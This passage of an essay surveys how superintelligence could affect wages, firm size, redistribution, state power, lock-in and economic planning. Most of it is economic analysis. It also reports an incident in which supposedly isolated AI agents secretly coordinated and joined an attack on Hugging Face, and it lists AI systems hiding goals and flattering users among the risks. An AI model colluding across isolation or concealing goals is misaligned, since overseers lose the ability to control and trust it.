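With an elasticity of 2, the labour share collapses but wages still rise more than fivefold, because the slight differences that remain between people and machines become valuable. Trammell and Korinek compare robots to immigrants. If immigrants have the same skills as existing workers, wages eventually return to their earlier level. If their skills differ, existing workers gain as a group, although those who do the same jobs as the immigrants can lose.

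Scarce natural resources make the outlook for wages worse, because machines and people compete for the same land, energy and minerals, and each additional worker of either kind adds less to output. Trammell and Korinek put the share of income that goes to natural resources at under 5%. If the share stayed at 5% and machines were perfect substitutes for people, wages would halve only after the combined number of workers and machines had grown about a millionfold. At 25%, they would halve after a sixteenfold increase. The share could also rise, because if an essential resource had no substitute, almost all income would eventually go to it and growth would stop.

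Wages also depend on which technology improves. Better tools for people raise $B$. Better robots can lower wages even when resources are plentiful, because investors buy robots instead of equipment for people. Trammell and Korinek show this in a model with one sector that uses only robots and another that uses workers and equipment. If equipment earns a third of the second sector's income, wages fall unless the technology that makes its workers productive improves more than half as fast as the robots do. If robots improved 20% a year, for example, the tools that people use would have to improve more than 10% a year to keep wages from falling.

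In a model based on economy-wide data, Korinek and Donghyun Suh found that wages rose at first and then dropped to a low level as machines steadily took over tasks. When machines take over some tasks, people move into the remaining ones with more and more machinery to support them, which makes them more productive. That gain disappears once machines can do those tasks too, so rising wages would be poor evidence that full automation is harmless. But Trammell and Korinek warn that the size of the eventual fall depends on how economists interpret past data, and they do not say which outcome is most likely.

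### Pay that follows the cost of computing

Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek summarise the economist Pascual Restrepo's (2025) argument in their *Introduction for "The Economics of Transformative AI"*, a collection of conference papers. Restrepo divides work into essential work, which the economy needs to keep growing, and accessory work, which is useful but dispensable. In his account, machines eventually take over all the essential work. People may keep some accessory work, but their wages converge to the cost of the computing power that could replace them, and labour's share of income approaches zero.

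The reasoning relies on opportunity cost, which is the value of the best alternative use of something. Suppose an AI system needs an hour on a computer to do what a translator does in an hour, and the computer could earn $5 in that hour by designing medicines. A firm would pay the translator up to $5. People can therefore keep jobs even when machines are better at everything, because the machines are more valuable in other uses, but those jobs may not pay enough to live on.

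Falling computing costs could push that limit down very quickly. If they fell fourfold each year, as Genewein and colleagues expect, work that takes $30 of computing today would take about 3 cents' worth in five years. However, if AI systems improved equally at everything, computing time would also earn more in other uses. Replacing the translator would take less computing time, but the higher value of that time could cancel out the saving. Pay would fall if machines improved faster at copying people than at other work.

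Restrepo's result covers work that computing power can reproduce, so it has little bearing on cases in which customers would not accept even a perfect copy of a person.

### The demand for people

Alex Imas, an economist at the University of Chicago and Google DeepMind, thinks this demand could be large. In *What Will Be Scarce?*, he argues that cheap manufactured goods would leave people with more money for a "relational sector", in which part of a product's value is that a human was involved. This sector could include live performances, childcare, religious services and handmade furniture. Baumol showed that services whose productivity grows slowly become relatively expensive. Imas also expects people to want more human service as they get richer, so both the quantity and the price could rise.

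In *Alex Imas and Phil Trammell*, an interview with the two economists, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel raised the main objection. People spend some of their money on services provided by other people and some on goods from automated factories, but the factories spend none of what they receive on baristas or ballerinas. If automated businesses mostly buy from each other, the human part of the economy becomes an ever smaller share of the total.

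Workers' income depends on how much output owners reinvest. Suppose that in the economy that has grown to 1,000 units, people spend a fifth of their consumption on human services, and these services are the only source of wages. If people consume all the output, workers receive 200 units, over three times their original 60. If owners reinvest 80% of output in more machines, people consume only 200 units and workers receive 40. In that case, a strong preference for human company would not keep wages up unless the investment eventually led to much higher consumption.

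In the interview, Imas answered sceptics with the case of David Ricardo, who warned two centuries ago that machines would destroy valuable jobs. Ricardo was right about the jobs, but people spent the money they saved on new services, and in 2026 the share of prime-age Americans with a job was close to its record. Trammell replied that no product has yet been fully automated, because people still work somewhere in the supply chain of every machine. This history is a good reason to distrust confident forecasts of mass unemployment, but throughout it workers could still move to tasks that machines could not do.

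Trammell and Korinek offer a less comforting comparison, with horses. Motor vehicles took over most of their work, yet Americans still spend a lot on horses, mainly for pleasure. Spending on an old-fashioned service can continue even as its share of the economy shrinks. But the number of horses fell sharply, and people, unlike horses, need wages to pay the rent.

Christian Catalini, a researcher at MIT Sloan, adds another kind of human work, checking AI's results. In his model, summarised in MIT Sloan's *In tomorrow's AI economy, what's the role of humans?* (2026), the cost of AI falls much faster than the cost of human checking, so checking becomes the valuable work. Once a superintelligence could do the checking too, human checkers would keep their pay only if customers or the law required a person to take responsibility.

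Imas says economists can't settle the matter because they have no good data on how people's spending on human services changes with income and prices. A useful test would be to offer shoppers two otherwise identical services, tell them that only one was provided by a person, and see how much more they paid for it as their incomes rose.

### Why firms stop growing

In 1937, the British economist Ronald Coase asked why companies exist when people could buy everything they need in the market. He answered that finding suppliers, agreeing terms and checking the results costs money, so organising work inside a firm is sometimes cheaper. But organising people gets harder as a firm grows, which limits its size. In *Organizing Intelligence* (2026), Imas, Koh and Legg study what happens to that limit when some of the workers are AI systems.

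They distinguish two abilities. Competence is how good workers are at tasks such as coding and writing, and it raises output in a firm of any size. Coordination is how well workers build on one another's work, and it determines how productivity changes as the firm grows. In their example, output per worker is

$$q \times e^{1.75\,m/(1+m)} \times (1+m)^{c-1}$$

where $q$ is competence, $m$ is the number of workers and $c$ is a score for coordination. The middle term is the benefit of dividing up the work, which is large at first and then levels off. The last term is the loss from meetings, misunderstandings and conflicting goals, and it keeps growing if $c$ is below 1. Output per worker is highest when the firm has

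$$m^*=\frac{1.75}{1-c}-1$$

workers. People in the example have a coordination score of 0.75, so the best size is six.

The example has six coders, with skills of 9 in coding and 1 in writing, and six writers with the reverse. A firm needs both skills, and the weaker one limits its output. A firm of six coders produces 5.0 units per person, while a firm of three coders and three writers produces 13.8. Merging two of these mixed firms would lower total output from 165.3 to 158.9, because the added coordination would reduce output by more than the extra division of labour would raise it.

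This explains how a team of people could outperform an AI system that is better than any one of them working alone. The mixed team's competence is 5, although no member scores above 1.8 alone. It also explains why good managers can earn so much. When Imas and colleagues add two coordinators who are bad at both coding and writing, each coordinator earns 2.41, compared with 0.70 working alone.

### What cooperating AI agents would change

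Copies of one AI system could coordinate far better than people do. They share the same internal model, can hand over a complete record of their work, and can pursue the same goal without career interests that conflict with it. In the formula, raising the coordination score from 0.75 to 0.9 increases the best firm size from 6 to about 16 workers, and a score of 0.99 raises it to 174. At a score of 1 there is no best size, because output per worker keeps rising as the firm grows.

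Imas and colleagues describe a sequence in which firms first shrink because managers with AI agents need fewer staff. Once the agents' ability to coordinate passes a threshold, a giant AI firm can suddenly replace many small ones. If its agents keep improving, the giant firm needs fewer of them to supply the whole market, so it shrinks too. People would lose jobs gradually if AI replaced them inside existing firms, but suddenly if AI firms drove those firms out of business.

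The paper stresses that these are consequences of its assumptions, not forecasts, and calls the formula somewhat ad hoc. A score of 1 is also hard to reach. A firm of identical agents could repeat the same mistake thousands of times, and it would still have to deal with human customers and suppliers.

Most of the cited evidence suggests that AI agents still work together poorly. In one 2025 study, multi-agent systems failed on 41% to 87% of tasks, often because agents lost information when they passed work on. In another, adding agents lowered performance on step-by-step planning by 39% to 70%. Those systems are now old, and METR's August 2026 investigation of an attack on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Agents can evidently organise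 in large numbers, but this does not show that they could run a productive company.

Imas wrote in November that AI's impact would probably appear in wages before it did in employment or market structure. This may be because pay can fall a long way before workers leave. In the example, a coder in a mixed firm earns 4.13 but could get only 0.25 outside it, so competition from AI could cut her pay by 94% before she would leave. Pay can also fall when AI makes someone more productive. A manager might become more valuable to her present firm, but then earn less once the industry reorganises into smaller firms that need less managing.

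In practice, employers rarely cut the pay of existing staff and often stop hiring instead. The employment gap that Brynjolfsson and colleagues found among young workers in jobs exposed to AI fits that pattern better than it fits Imas's prediction, although the cause of the gap is still disputed.

Current evidence on firm size is mixed. El Español's *El gigante y el solitario* (2026) reports on a study of 2,596 American companies by Srinivasan, Chen and Chintha, in which the shares of leading firms with many AI-exposed staff beat those of their competitors by 39 percentage points in the two years after ChatGPT appeared. Only firms that already had assets such as research knowledge and people skilled in handling data had this advantage, and share prices reflect investors' expectations rather than firms' results. Small firms can also do well. Outlook Business' *The Billion-Dollar Company of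 One Is Coming. Is India Inc Ready?* puts revenue per employee at nearly $5 million for Midjourney, an image-generation company with about forty staff, compared with around $50,000 for a large Indian IT services firm. Both trends could continue if AI makes it cheaper to buy outside services and to manage a huge organisation.

### What stays scarce

Some things would remain scarce even if Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, is right that people worry too much about limited resources. He expects fusion power, asteroid mining and fuel from seawater, according to a book about him quoted in Faster, Please!'s *A serious paper about the path to superintelligence*.

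Land is the clearest case because its supply is fixed. In the earlier table, when resources earn 5% of income and machines are perfect substitutes, a worker's pay buys 18% fewer goods. But total output rises 42-fold and resource owners still receive 5% of it, so rents rise 42-fold too. The worker can afford only one-fiftieth as much land. Measuring wages in manufactured goods would miss most of the loss.

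Energy could become much cheaper, but a growing stock of machines would use more of it, and households would have to compete with data centres to buy it. Status is scarce by definition because it depends on rank, however rich people become. Attention is also limited, so even if superintelligent systems could make a million excellent films a year, each person would have time to watch only a small fraction of them.

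Google DeepMind advertised for an economist whose job would include questioning assumptions about scarcity, wealth and distribution, according to Business Today's *Google DeepMind to study how economies function after AGI*. Some writers expect scarcity to largely disappear as a source of conflict. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) contrast that view with Jens Jørund Tyssedal's argument, in a forthcoming paper, that AI cannot end scarcity.

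The models support Tyssedal on this point. Scarcity, opportunity cost and prices all remain in them and help explain the results. The wage in Restrepo's model, for example, is an opportunity cost. Someone still has to decide whether a power station supplies a hospital or a data centre, and choosing one means giving up the other.

Regularities that economists observed while machines needed people may not last. Kaldor observed a constant growth rate and a constant labour share of income, but neither would stay constant if machines became good enough substitutes for people. Investment would also no longer reliably raise wages, and coordination problems might no longer limit the size of firms. New kinds of work have partly replaced the jobs that machines took over, but Trammell and Korinek think this would stop helping workers once machines had every ability that people have, because machines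 could do the new work too. Economists could still analyse this new economy with largely the same concepts.

### Ways to spread the income

In the opening example, replacing all the wages workers used to earn would take only 6% of the new output. A public fund that owned a tenth of all capital would receive 97 units a year, more than the original 60 units of wages. It would be difficult to get the money from the owners of capital, and to pay for support before output has grown.

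Jacobs and Imas (2026), in *Economic Policy for AGI*, compare eleven policies by how well they protect people's welfare and their say over their own lives, how feasible they are, and whether they would work in different scenarios. A Google DeepMind paper, also called *Economic Policy for AGI*, compares twenty-four policies and recommends starting with a negative income tax, supported by help for selected industries. Its assessment relies on an automated multi-agent method, which can organise the arguments but can't show how the policies would work in practice.

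A negative income tax pays people with low earnings and reduces the payment as they earn more. With a guarantee of $20,000 and a reduction of 50 cents for every dollar earned, someone who earns $10,000 would receive $15,000 and have $25,000 in total. People still gain from working under this system. A universal basic income pays everyone the same amount, so it requires much larger payments. Both need a source of revenue, and Agrawal and colleagues point out that taxes on wages cannot work once labour income has almost disappeared.

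Governments could tax capital instead, but owners might move data centres and profits abroad, and high taxes could slow investment. Governments could also tax land, which owners cannot move. Natural resources earn under 5% of income, too little to fund much today, but 5% of an economy ten times larger would nearly equal the wages in the opening example. However, taxing all of that income would wipe out much of the wealth of ordinary homeowners.

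A public fund that owns shares in AI companies and pays dividends to every citizen would give people income without an annual vote on taxes. Alaska has paid residents a dividend from its oil fund since 1982. But a government would have to buy the shares before they became very expensive, or seize them, and whoever managed the fund would have great influence over the most important companies in the country.

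Other proposals try to protect income from work. Governments could encourage technology that makes workers more productive instead of replacing them. Trammell and Korinek doubt that this could last, because the higher wages rose, the more firms would gain by building replacements, and the more output society would forgo by holding those replacements back. The policy might still delay the replacement of workers. Outlook Business recommends tying pensions and other benefits to the worker instead of the employer. This would help self-employed people but do little for people with no work.

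The political scientist Andy Hall objects to redistribution plans that come from AI companies. In a May 2026 essay, excerpted in BrothersJudd Blog's *Achieving Abel* (2026), he argues that people usually force such bargains on the powerful, and that companies can't hand one down to a public that has not yet decided what it wants. His objection is to who makes the offer, so it would not apply to a negative income tax that voters had demanded.

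Money also wouldn't replace everything people get from a job. Agrawal and colleagues describe work by the economist Betsey Stevenson on how women found new purposes after machines took over much of their housework. Her example is encouraging, but many of those women moved into paid work, which might not be available this time.

Countries without AI companies have the hardest problem. Susan Athey and Fiona Scott Morton, whose paper is in the same collection, describe a "double harm" in which foreign AI replaces a country's workers while the few companies that supply it charge high prices. The profits then go abroad, where the country's own government may be unable to tax them.

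## Institutions, power and the course of history

The owner of a million robots keeps the income from them only while courts and police protect the property, and a public fund pays dividends only while its managers obey the law. Economic models of automation mostly assume that such institutions will last. To judge whether the institutions would survive, social scientists would have to analyze a society in which some members are far more intelligent than any human.

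### Prediction without full understanding

Vinge expected the human era to end shortly after the creation of superhuman intelligence, and thought existing models would fail at that point. Economists can predict how shoppers respond to a higher price partly because they know how people think and what they want, but they would not know this about a superintelligence.

People might predict some things about a superintelligence even if they couldn't follow its plans, just as a crow can learn when seed appears without understanding why a farmer sows a field. For example, they could know that a superintelligence needs energy, and that two systems seeking the same power station are in conflict. Such conclusions are useful but limited, because people couldn't work out from them which laws a superintelligence would obey.

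The economist Glen Weyl of Microsoft Research argues that superintelligence has existed for thousands of years as a collective system that regulates itself, according to Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence* (2025). If so, social scientists have been studying it all along. But the collectives they know consist of people, who think at human speed and can refuse to take part.

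### Hanson's copied minds

In *The Age of Em* (2016), Hanson makes the problem easier by choosing a less alien machine, a copy of a human brain that runs on a computer. He calls these copies ems, short for emulations, and assumes that engineers can make them cheaply. He then applies standard economics and other accepted science to this world, one topic at a time, to build a detailed and consistent scenario. He usually assumes competitive markets with little regulation.

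He concludes that wages would fall to roughly the cost of running a copy. Suppose an em lawyer earns $30 an hour and costs $1 an hour to run. Whoever makes another copy gains $29 an hour, so people keep making copies until competition pushes the pay close to $1. This would happen even if most lawyers refused to be copied, as long as a few good ones agreed.

Hanson also expects most ems to be copies of fewer than a thousand people, because employers would want only the most productive workers. Copies of the same person share a past and know one another's character, so they can trust each other more easily. He therefore expects them to form clans that borrow money, train their members and act together in politics.

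His third conclusion is that ems who work together would crowd into a few dense cities, because long-distance replies would seem slow to them. A typical em in the scenario thinks about a thousand times faster than a person, so a tenth of a millisecond feels like a tenth of a second. A signal can travel 15 kilometres and back in that time, but a reply from 1,500 kilometres away would seem to take ten seconds. A four-year term of office would feel like 4,000 years, so political calendars would also stop making sense.

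An Econlib review (2016) accepts Hanson's premise but finds his reasoning not very rigorous. Long chains of reasoning are a problem for any such scenario, because ten steps that are each 90% likely all hold only 35% of the time. Hanson's scenario also depends heavily on the assumption of little regulation, since a law that limited copying could keep wages well above running costs.

The leading AI systems of 2026 are not copied brains, which weakens some of Hanson's arguments more than others. His arguments about wages and cities depend only on workers being fast and easy to copy, but his argument about clans depends on workers trusting each other as people do.

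Hanson's method does not refute Vinge, because ems are still human minds, only faster and more numerous. In the Scientific American interview *When Simulations Replace Reality*, Hanson defends using standard theories to study the future, but says he does not know what kind of economy would follow the age of ems.

### A state that no longer needs its taxpayers

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) applies social theory to a slower change, which requires neither an intelligence explosion nor machines that try to seize power. It argues that states, markets and cultures serve people for two reasons. People deliberately steer them, for example by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. These systems also need people to function, so they eventually collapse if they fail to meet basic human needs. This dependence is easy to overlook because every society so far has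 had it.

Suppose a state taxes all income at 30%, output is 100 units and workers earn 60 of them. Workers then pay 18 of the 30 units of revenue, so the government has a strong reason to keep them educated, healthy and willing to cooperate. Kulveit and colleagues cite the sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued that states became more responsive to their citizens largely because they depended on them for money and soldiers.

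Now suppose machines raise output to 1,000 units while the labour share falls to 3%. At the same tax rate, revenue is 300 units, of which workers pay 9. If every worker stopped paying tax, the state would lose 3% of its revenue, compared with 60% before. It therefore has much less reason to invest in workers and much more reason to please the owners of the machines.

The state would next need fewer people to enforce its decisions. Soldiers and police can refuse orders, and a government can't badly mistreat the families it recruits them from. Automated forces would remove both limits, and AI surveillance might let the government stop protests before they grew. Laws could also become so complex that citizens needed an AI system to understand them. Elections might continue, but a government that ignored the result would risk less than it would today.

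Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to drive these changes, since a state that kept people in all these roles could fall behind its rivals. Citizens might try to use the state to protect their place in the economy, but companies that profited from replacing them would have more and more money to influence politicians and public opinion.

The closest existing comparison is rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue and often give their citizens little say. Norway, however, has earned a great deal from oil and stayed democratic, perhaps because its democracy was already strong when oil was found in 1969. But Norway still needs people to staff its offices, police and army, so it is evidence only about the part of the argument that concerns revenue.

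In the milder version of disempowerment, people live well on dividends or public payments but have little influence over what the economy produces or what the state decides. In the severe version, machines outbid them for land and energy until many can't afford necessities.

### Who would lose power

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a detailed reply, argues that if wages disappear, income will go to the people who own the machines and other capital, so power will be concentrated among a few people rather than lost to humans altogether. It also argues that competition would not force owners to let AI systems keep their earnings. Presidents and the heads of AI companies could ask truthful AI advisers whether they were about to lose control, and only a few dozen people would have to agree on how to prevent it.

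This reply assumes that developers have solved alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably do what people want. Under that assumption, the author guesses that a future in which everyone loses power is about a tenth as likely as either an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. The author also thinks that handing decisions to well-aligned systems could be an improvement, and that people would have time to respond to a gradual problem.

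The objection about ownership is convincing on its own point, but it doesn't refute most of the argument about taxes. The author accepts that a state could lose its reason to serve most citizens. For someone who owns no capital, rule by a few dozen owners might not be much better than rule by machines.

The reply also warns that people might prefer AI systems that flatter them and play down distant risks. Those who wanted truthful systems would become a shrinking minority, and companies would have less and less reason to serve them. The reply's author found this version of the danger more convincing than expected.

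The philosopher Petr Jedlička argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) that such scenarios show society sliding towards disaster without serious opposition. The feedback loops in them only make matters worse, but in practice people who lose jobs or rights often organise. Their opposition could slow the change, reverse it or send countries in different directions.

Kulveit and colleagues consider resistance, but they expect it to get harder as people become less necessary. The disagreement is therefore about timing. Strikes and tax protests would work best before machines had taken over most work, but at that stage many people might not yet see a reason to protest.

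Jedlička adds that expectations could disrupt society before the technology does. If customers believe a healthy bank is about to fail, they withdraw their money and it fails. He uses the term "social singularity" for a sudden social change that people cause because they expect a technological one. Students might abandon a profession, or a government might seize an AI company, because of what they expect to happen in five years.

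### When one actor can out-think the others

Courts, legislatures, rival companies and foreign governments can restrain a powerful actor only if they notice what it is doing and respond in time. Chan and colleagues argue that these checks work only while no actor can vastly out-think and out-execute the others.

Checks on power could fail in several ways. A state might turn a small lead in military research into a decisive one, for instance in cyber operations. Someone with secret access to the best AI systems might use them to persuade key decision-makers. Later, when machines did much of a government's work, someone trying to seize power would need the cooperation of far fewer people.

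When AI progress speeds up, a lead of the same length in time becomes a larger gap in capability. Suppose one company is six months ahead of its nearest rival. If both start advancing ten times faster and stay six months apart, the gap becomes equivalent to five years of progress at today's pace. The rival's best system may then be too weak to detect or counter what the leader's system can do.

Others doubt that one project could get so far ahead. *Taking superintelligence seriously* (Brundage, 2015), a review of Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, quotes Hanson's objection that intelligence consists of many separate mental abilities. On this view, no single improvement would raise them all, and a project that improved one ability would still rely on the rest of the world for the others. Chan and colleagues also acknowledge that new abilities may spread quickly to rivals, and that AI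 could make the world more stable in areas where it helps defenders most.

Nuclear deterrence would be hard for a superintelligence to undermine, because a country needs only a few surviving weapons to retaliate. Rendall and colleagues discuss fears that a superintelligence could locate submarines and mobile missile launchers, or build an impenetrable missile defence. The political scientist James Fearon thinks other countries could take countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome.

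Even if Fearon is right, a government that expected to lose its deterrent might attack first. Governments would also find it harder to judge the balance of power, because they can count a rival's missiles but can't measure how capable its AI systems are. Two countries could therefore go to war, each expecting to win.

### A century of decisions in a decade

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes a thought experiment in which the events of 1925 to 2025 happen ten times faster. The Manhattan Project would launch about three months before the bombing of Hiroshima. The Cuban missile crisis would last 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that if forced to decide within 24 hours, they would have chosen a quite different and much riskier course.

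People would not think or negotiate faster just because technology advanced faster. If everything sped up equally, the same history would take less time. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare the uneven speedup to a century with the usual amount of technological change in which everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

They expect many major decisions, which they call grand challenges, to arrive close together.

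| Challenge | Example |
|---|---|
| Control of AI systems | Systems hide goals that conflict with people's |
| Destructive technology | Engineered diseases, swarms of tiny drones or far larger nuclear arsenals |
| Concentrated power | A leader replaces soldiers and officials with loyal machines |
| Digital minds | Companies run vast numbers of systems that may or may not be conscious |
| Space | The first country to use resources beyond Earth gains a lasting advantage |
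| Competition | Countries that take shortcuts on safety grow faster than careful ones |
| Public reasoning | Persuasive machines mislead people, or people stop trusting good advice |
| Abundance | New wealth makes everyone rich, or only a few |

Decisions about one challenge would affect the others. If a small country gave digital minds one vote each out of concern for their welfare, a single system could outvote the human citizens by making ten million copies of itself before election day. But if digital minds were conscious and had no rights, their owners could mistreat them on an enormous scale.

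AI systems might also help society handle the challenges that superintelligence creates. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest AI negotiators that exchange secrets, output only an agreement and forget everything else, which would allow some deals that people can't reach today. They also cite an experiment in which short conversations with GPT-4 reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories by about 20%. But some challenges could arrive before such systems are good enough to help. Rivals may also find it easier to agree to share power before any of them knows who would otherwise win.

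The list assigns no probabilities to its items, and how close together they arrive depends on the speed of physical work. Persuasion and digital minds mostly require computers, so they could arise within months of each other. Asteroid mining requires rockets, factories and launch sites. If those took decades to build, governments would have more time to deal with each problem separately.

### Rules that could last indefinitely

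Lock-in is when a set of rules, values or rulers becomes very hard to change for a very long time. Regimes often change because dictators die, their successors want different things, or supporters lose faith. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argued in 2022 that advanced AI could remove many such causes of change, and that AI-run institutions might pursue the same goals for millions of years or longer.

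A computer can store an exact description of a set of values, or a whole AI system that has them, and repair errors by comparing several copies. If each copy has a 1% chance of damage between checks, a majority of three copies will be damaged about once in 3,400 checks, and a majority of nine about once in 80 million. In this argument, AI systems with those values would then run the government and its security forces. They would not age, and if one changed, the government could replace it with an earlier copy.

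MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that constitutions and scriptures already last for centuries because people can copy the text exactly, but the people who interpret it change. The US Supreme Court read the constitutional promise of equal protection as permitting racial segregation in 1896 and as forbidding it in public schools in 1954. Lock-in would preserve the interpreter as well as the text. An AI judge copied from 1896 could have given the same ruling in 1954.

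Other technology could help a regime last. Better surveillance and lie detection could expose opponents, and people might learn to alter their own or their children's preferences so that nobody wanted change. Countries could also have machines enforce a treaty permanently, even if all of them later regretted signing it. Permanent enforcement might be welcome for a ban on biological weapons but alarming for a treaty that divided up the Solar System.

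There are good reasons to doubt such stability. The calculation about copies assumes that their errors are independent, but a hacker who found one flaw could exploit it in all nine. Developers would also have to give the systems the right values before copying them, which they can't yet do reliably. And the regime would have to prevent any rival, at home or abroad, from becoming strong enough to overthrow it.

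Situations that the law didn't anticipate are a deeper problem. A law about owning farmland doesn't determine who owns an asteroid or whether a digital mind can own anything. An AI system that couldn't learn would apply such a law badly, while one that could learn might gradually change how it interpreted the law. Designers would need a system that kept its values fixed while its understanding of the world changed, and nobody has shown that this is possible over centuries, let alone millions of years. Even so, a cruel regime that lasted only 500 years would be a disaster for the people who had to live under it.

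### Early evidence from groups of AI agents

Researchers can already study societies of AI agents, though not superintelligent ones. In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2025), Ariel Flint Ashery, Luca Maria Aiello and Andrea Baronchelli repeatedly paired language-model agents. Each agent chose a name from a list and earned a reward if its partner chose the same one. The agents remembered only their own recent meetings, yet groups of up to 200 settled on a shared name without a leader.

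Groups sometimes favoured one name even when agents tested alone had shown no preference. A large enough minority that always chose another name could also overturn the convention. Both results suggest that developers can't predict how a group will behave just by testing its members one at a time.

Agents have also organised themselves during less artificial tasks, as in the ineffective boycott of cheats in Paglieri and colleagues' mathematics experiment and the unplanned coordination behind the attack on Hugging Face.

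These results give Hanson's approach some support, because the machines showed familiar patterns such as conventions, minority influence and weak enforcement. But language models learn from human writing, so they may be imitating human groups. Systems that learned mainly by interacting with one another might behave very differently. Researchers could test this by letting both kinds of agent make and enforce their own rules for months to see whether the same institutions appeared.

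### The politics of the prediction

Some critics think the discussion of superintelligence distracts from power that people already hold. O'Sullivan, in *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (2025), argues that the loudest warnings come from the people building the technology, and that these warnings make company leaders look like indispensable guardians, which helps them raise money and avoid democratic control. Meanwhile, he writes, politicians neglect warehouse workers whose every movement is monitored by software, and people who suffer psychological harm from sorting violent images to train AI systems.

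O'Sullivan's main example of how companies behave is OpenAI's crisis of November 2023. The board, whose duty was to humanity and not to investors, dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, because it doubted his candour. Most of the staff threatened to leave, Microsoft offered to hire them, and Altman returned within days. He concludes that commercial interests prevailed over the company's stated mission.

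He also objects to the idea that superintelligence is inevitable. Since the middle of the twentieth century, forecasters have promised human-level AI within a couple of decades, and he thinks such predictions attract the money that makes them seem true. Investors fund the largest models because they expect a breakthrough, researchers follow the money, and other kinds of AI get less funding.

This is a strong argument against treating superintelligence as inevitable, since companies choose what to build and governments choose what to permit. It is also a good reason to discount executives' forecasts when they are raising money. It does not show that superintelligence is impossible or that its effects would be small, because people can profit from a true prediction. Good predicted an intelligence explosion in 1965, long before any AI company could benefit from the idea. O'Sullivan grants that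 abstract work on superintelligence clarified questions about control and long-term risk.

Concerns about present harms and about superintelligence can also lead to the same policies. O'Sullivan proposes public or cooperative ownership of important computing resources, and a rule that developers must show a system is safe before releasing it. Both proposals would help preserve the checks on power that Chan and colleagues fear losing.

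## Whether machines or governments could plan such an economy

If the public owned the most important computers, as O'Sullivan proposes, someone would have to decide what the computers work on. Private owners decide largely by comparing prices. A superintelligence might instead plan the whole economy, choosing what each factory makes and where each product goes. Economists have argued for more than a century about whether such planning is possible. A government that kept its markets would have a different planning problem, changing its laws quickly enough.

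### Prices and scattered knowledge

The socialist calculation debate began in 1920 with *Economic Calculation in the Socialist Commonwealth*, by the Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises. Mises accepted that people under socialism would still trade consumer goods, for example by giving up cinema tickets to hear more music. But the state would own every machine and raw material, so nobody would buy or sell them and they would have no prices.

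Mises thought that without those prices, planners could not tell whether they were wasting resources. Suppose a factory can make a part with 10 kilograms of tin and 2 hours of labour, or with 4 kilograms and 5 hours. Without a common unit, nobody can tell which method is cheaper. If tin costs $9 a kilogram and labour $20 an hour, the first method costs $130 and the second $136. He adds, in a passage included in *The Mises Reader*, that a producer who can't make a profit at market prices learns that others have a better use for the same materials.

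In the 1930s the Polish economist Oskar Lange replied that a socialist state could find the right prices by trial and error. It would raise the price of a good whenever there was a shortage and lower it whenever there was a surplus.

Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, argued that the real difficulty in planning is that the facts planners need are scattered among millions of people. If planners had all the facts, they could work out the best use of resources. But a shipper knows which steamers are sailing half empty this week, and a foreman knows which machine is idle. Statistics leave out such details because they lump together things that differ in place and quality.

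Prices let people use this knowledge without collecting it. If a tin mine closes and the price of tin rises to $12, the factory's first method costs $160 and the second costs $148. The factory switches to the method that saves tin, although nobody there knows the mine has closed.

Hayek accepted that a group of well-chosen experts might be best placed to use scientific knowledge, the kind of knowledge in which a superintelligence would be strongest. He also argued that economic problems arise only because things change. Faster research would bring more change, so a superintelligent planner would have more to plan than any earlier planner.

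Lange returned to the debate in *The Computer and the Market* (1967). He wrote that if the difficulty was solving thousands of equations, a computer could do it in less than a second. He called the market a slow, old-fashioned computing device that also produces business cycles. But he conceded that some economic processes might be too complex for any computer, and that markets would have to handle those.

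Lange also thought current prices were a poor guide to long-term investment, because large investments change incomes, technology and what people want. This would be a bigger problem in an economy that doubled every two or three years. Planners would face it too, since nobody can list the inputs for a product that researchers haven't yet invented.

### How much computing a plan needs

In 1962 the computer scientist Victor Glushkov proposed a national computer network for planning the Soviet economy, and the CIA set up a task force in response, according to Cosmos Institute's *AI won’t fix central planning*. The statistician Cosma Shalizi's *In Soviet Union, Optimization Problem Solves You* (2012) estimates how much computing an ideal plan would take.

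Shalizi starts with linear programming, a method for finding the best mix of outputs when inputs rise in proportion to output. Let $n$ be the number of quantities the planner has to choose, $m$ the number of limits on them, and $\varepsilon$ the error the planner will accept. The best guarantee he found was that the number of steps grows in proportion to

$$(m+n)^{3/2}\,n^2\,\log\frac{1}{\varepsilon}$$

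If the number of limits grows in proportion to the number of products, $n$, planning time grows as $n^{3.5}$. Twice as many products take about 11 times as long to plan, and a thousand times as many take about 30 billion times as long.

The Soviet Union had about 12 million products in 1983. In 2012 a desktop computer could solve a problem of that size in a few minutes, and Shalizi generously assumed it would take one second. But a winter coat in Moscow is no use to someone in Smolensk, so the plan has to treat coats in the two cities as different products. The table shows what follows from his figures.

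| Plan | Time on computers of that speed |
|---|---|
| 12 million products in one place | 1 second |
| The same products in 1,000 places | 1,000 years |
| 1,000 places, accepting an error of 1% instead of one in a million | 330 years |
| 1,000 places, a million computers sharing the work perfectly | 9 hours |
| A million places, a million computers sharing the work perfectly | 30 million years |

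Accepting a rougher plan saves little computing time, because that time depends only on the logarithm of the error allowed. Faster hardware helps much more. Shalizi thought computers would need about half a century to become 30 billion times faster. Genewein and colleagues report growth rates for hardware and spending that would increase total computing power that much in about 18 years, although spending could not keep growing so fast for so long.

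A data centre has far more computing power than one desktop machine, so the thousand-year estimate is no longer a good guide to what a government could do. The work could not be divided perfectly among its processors, because each step depends on earlier ones. But the formula covers the hardest problems of a given size. Most products use only a few others as direct inputs, and a method that exploits this might need far fewer steps.

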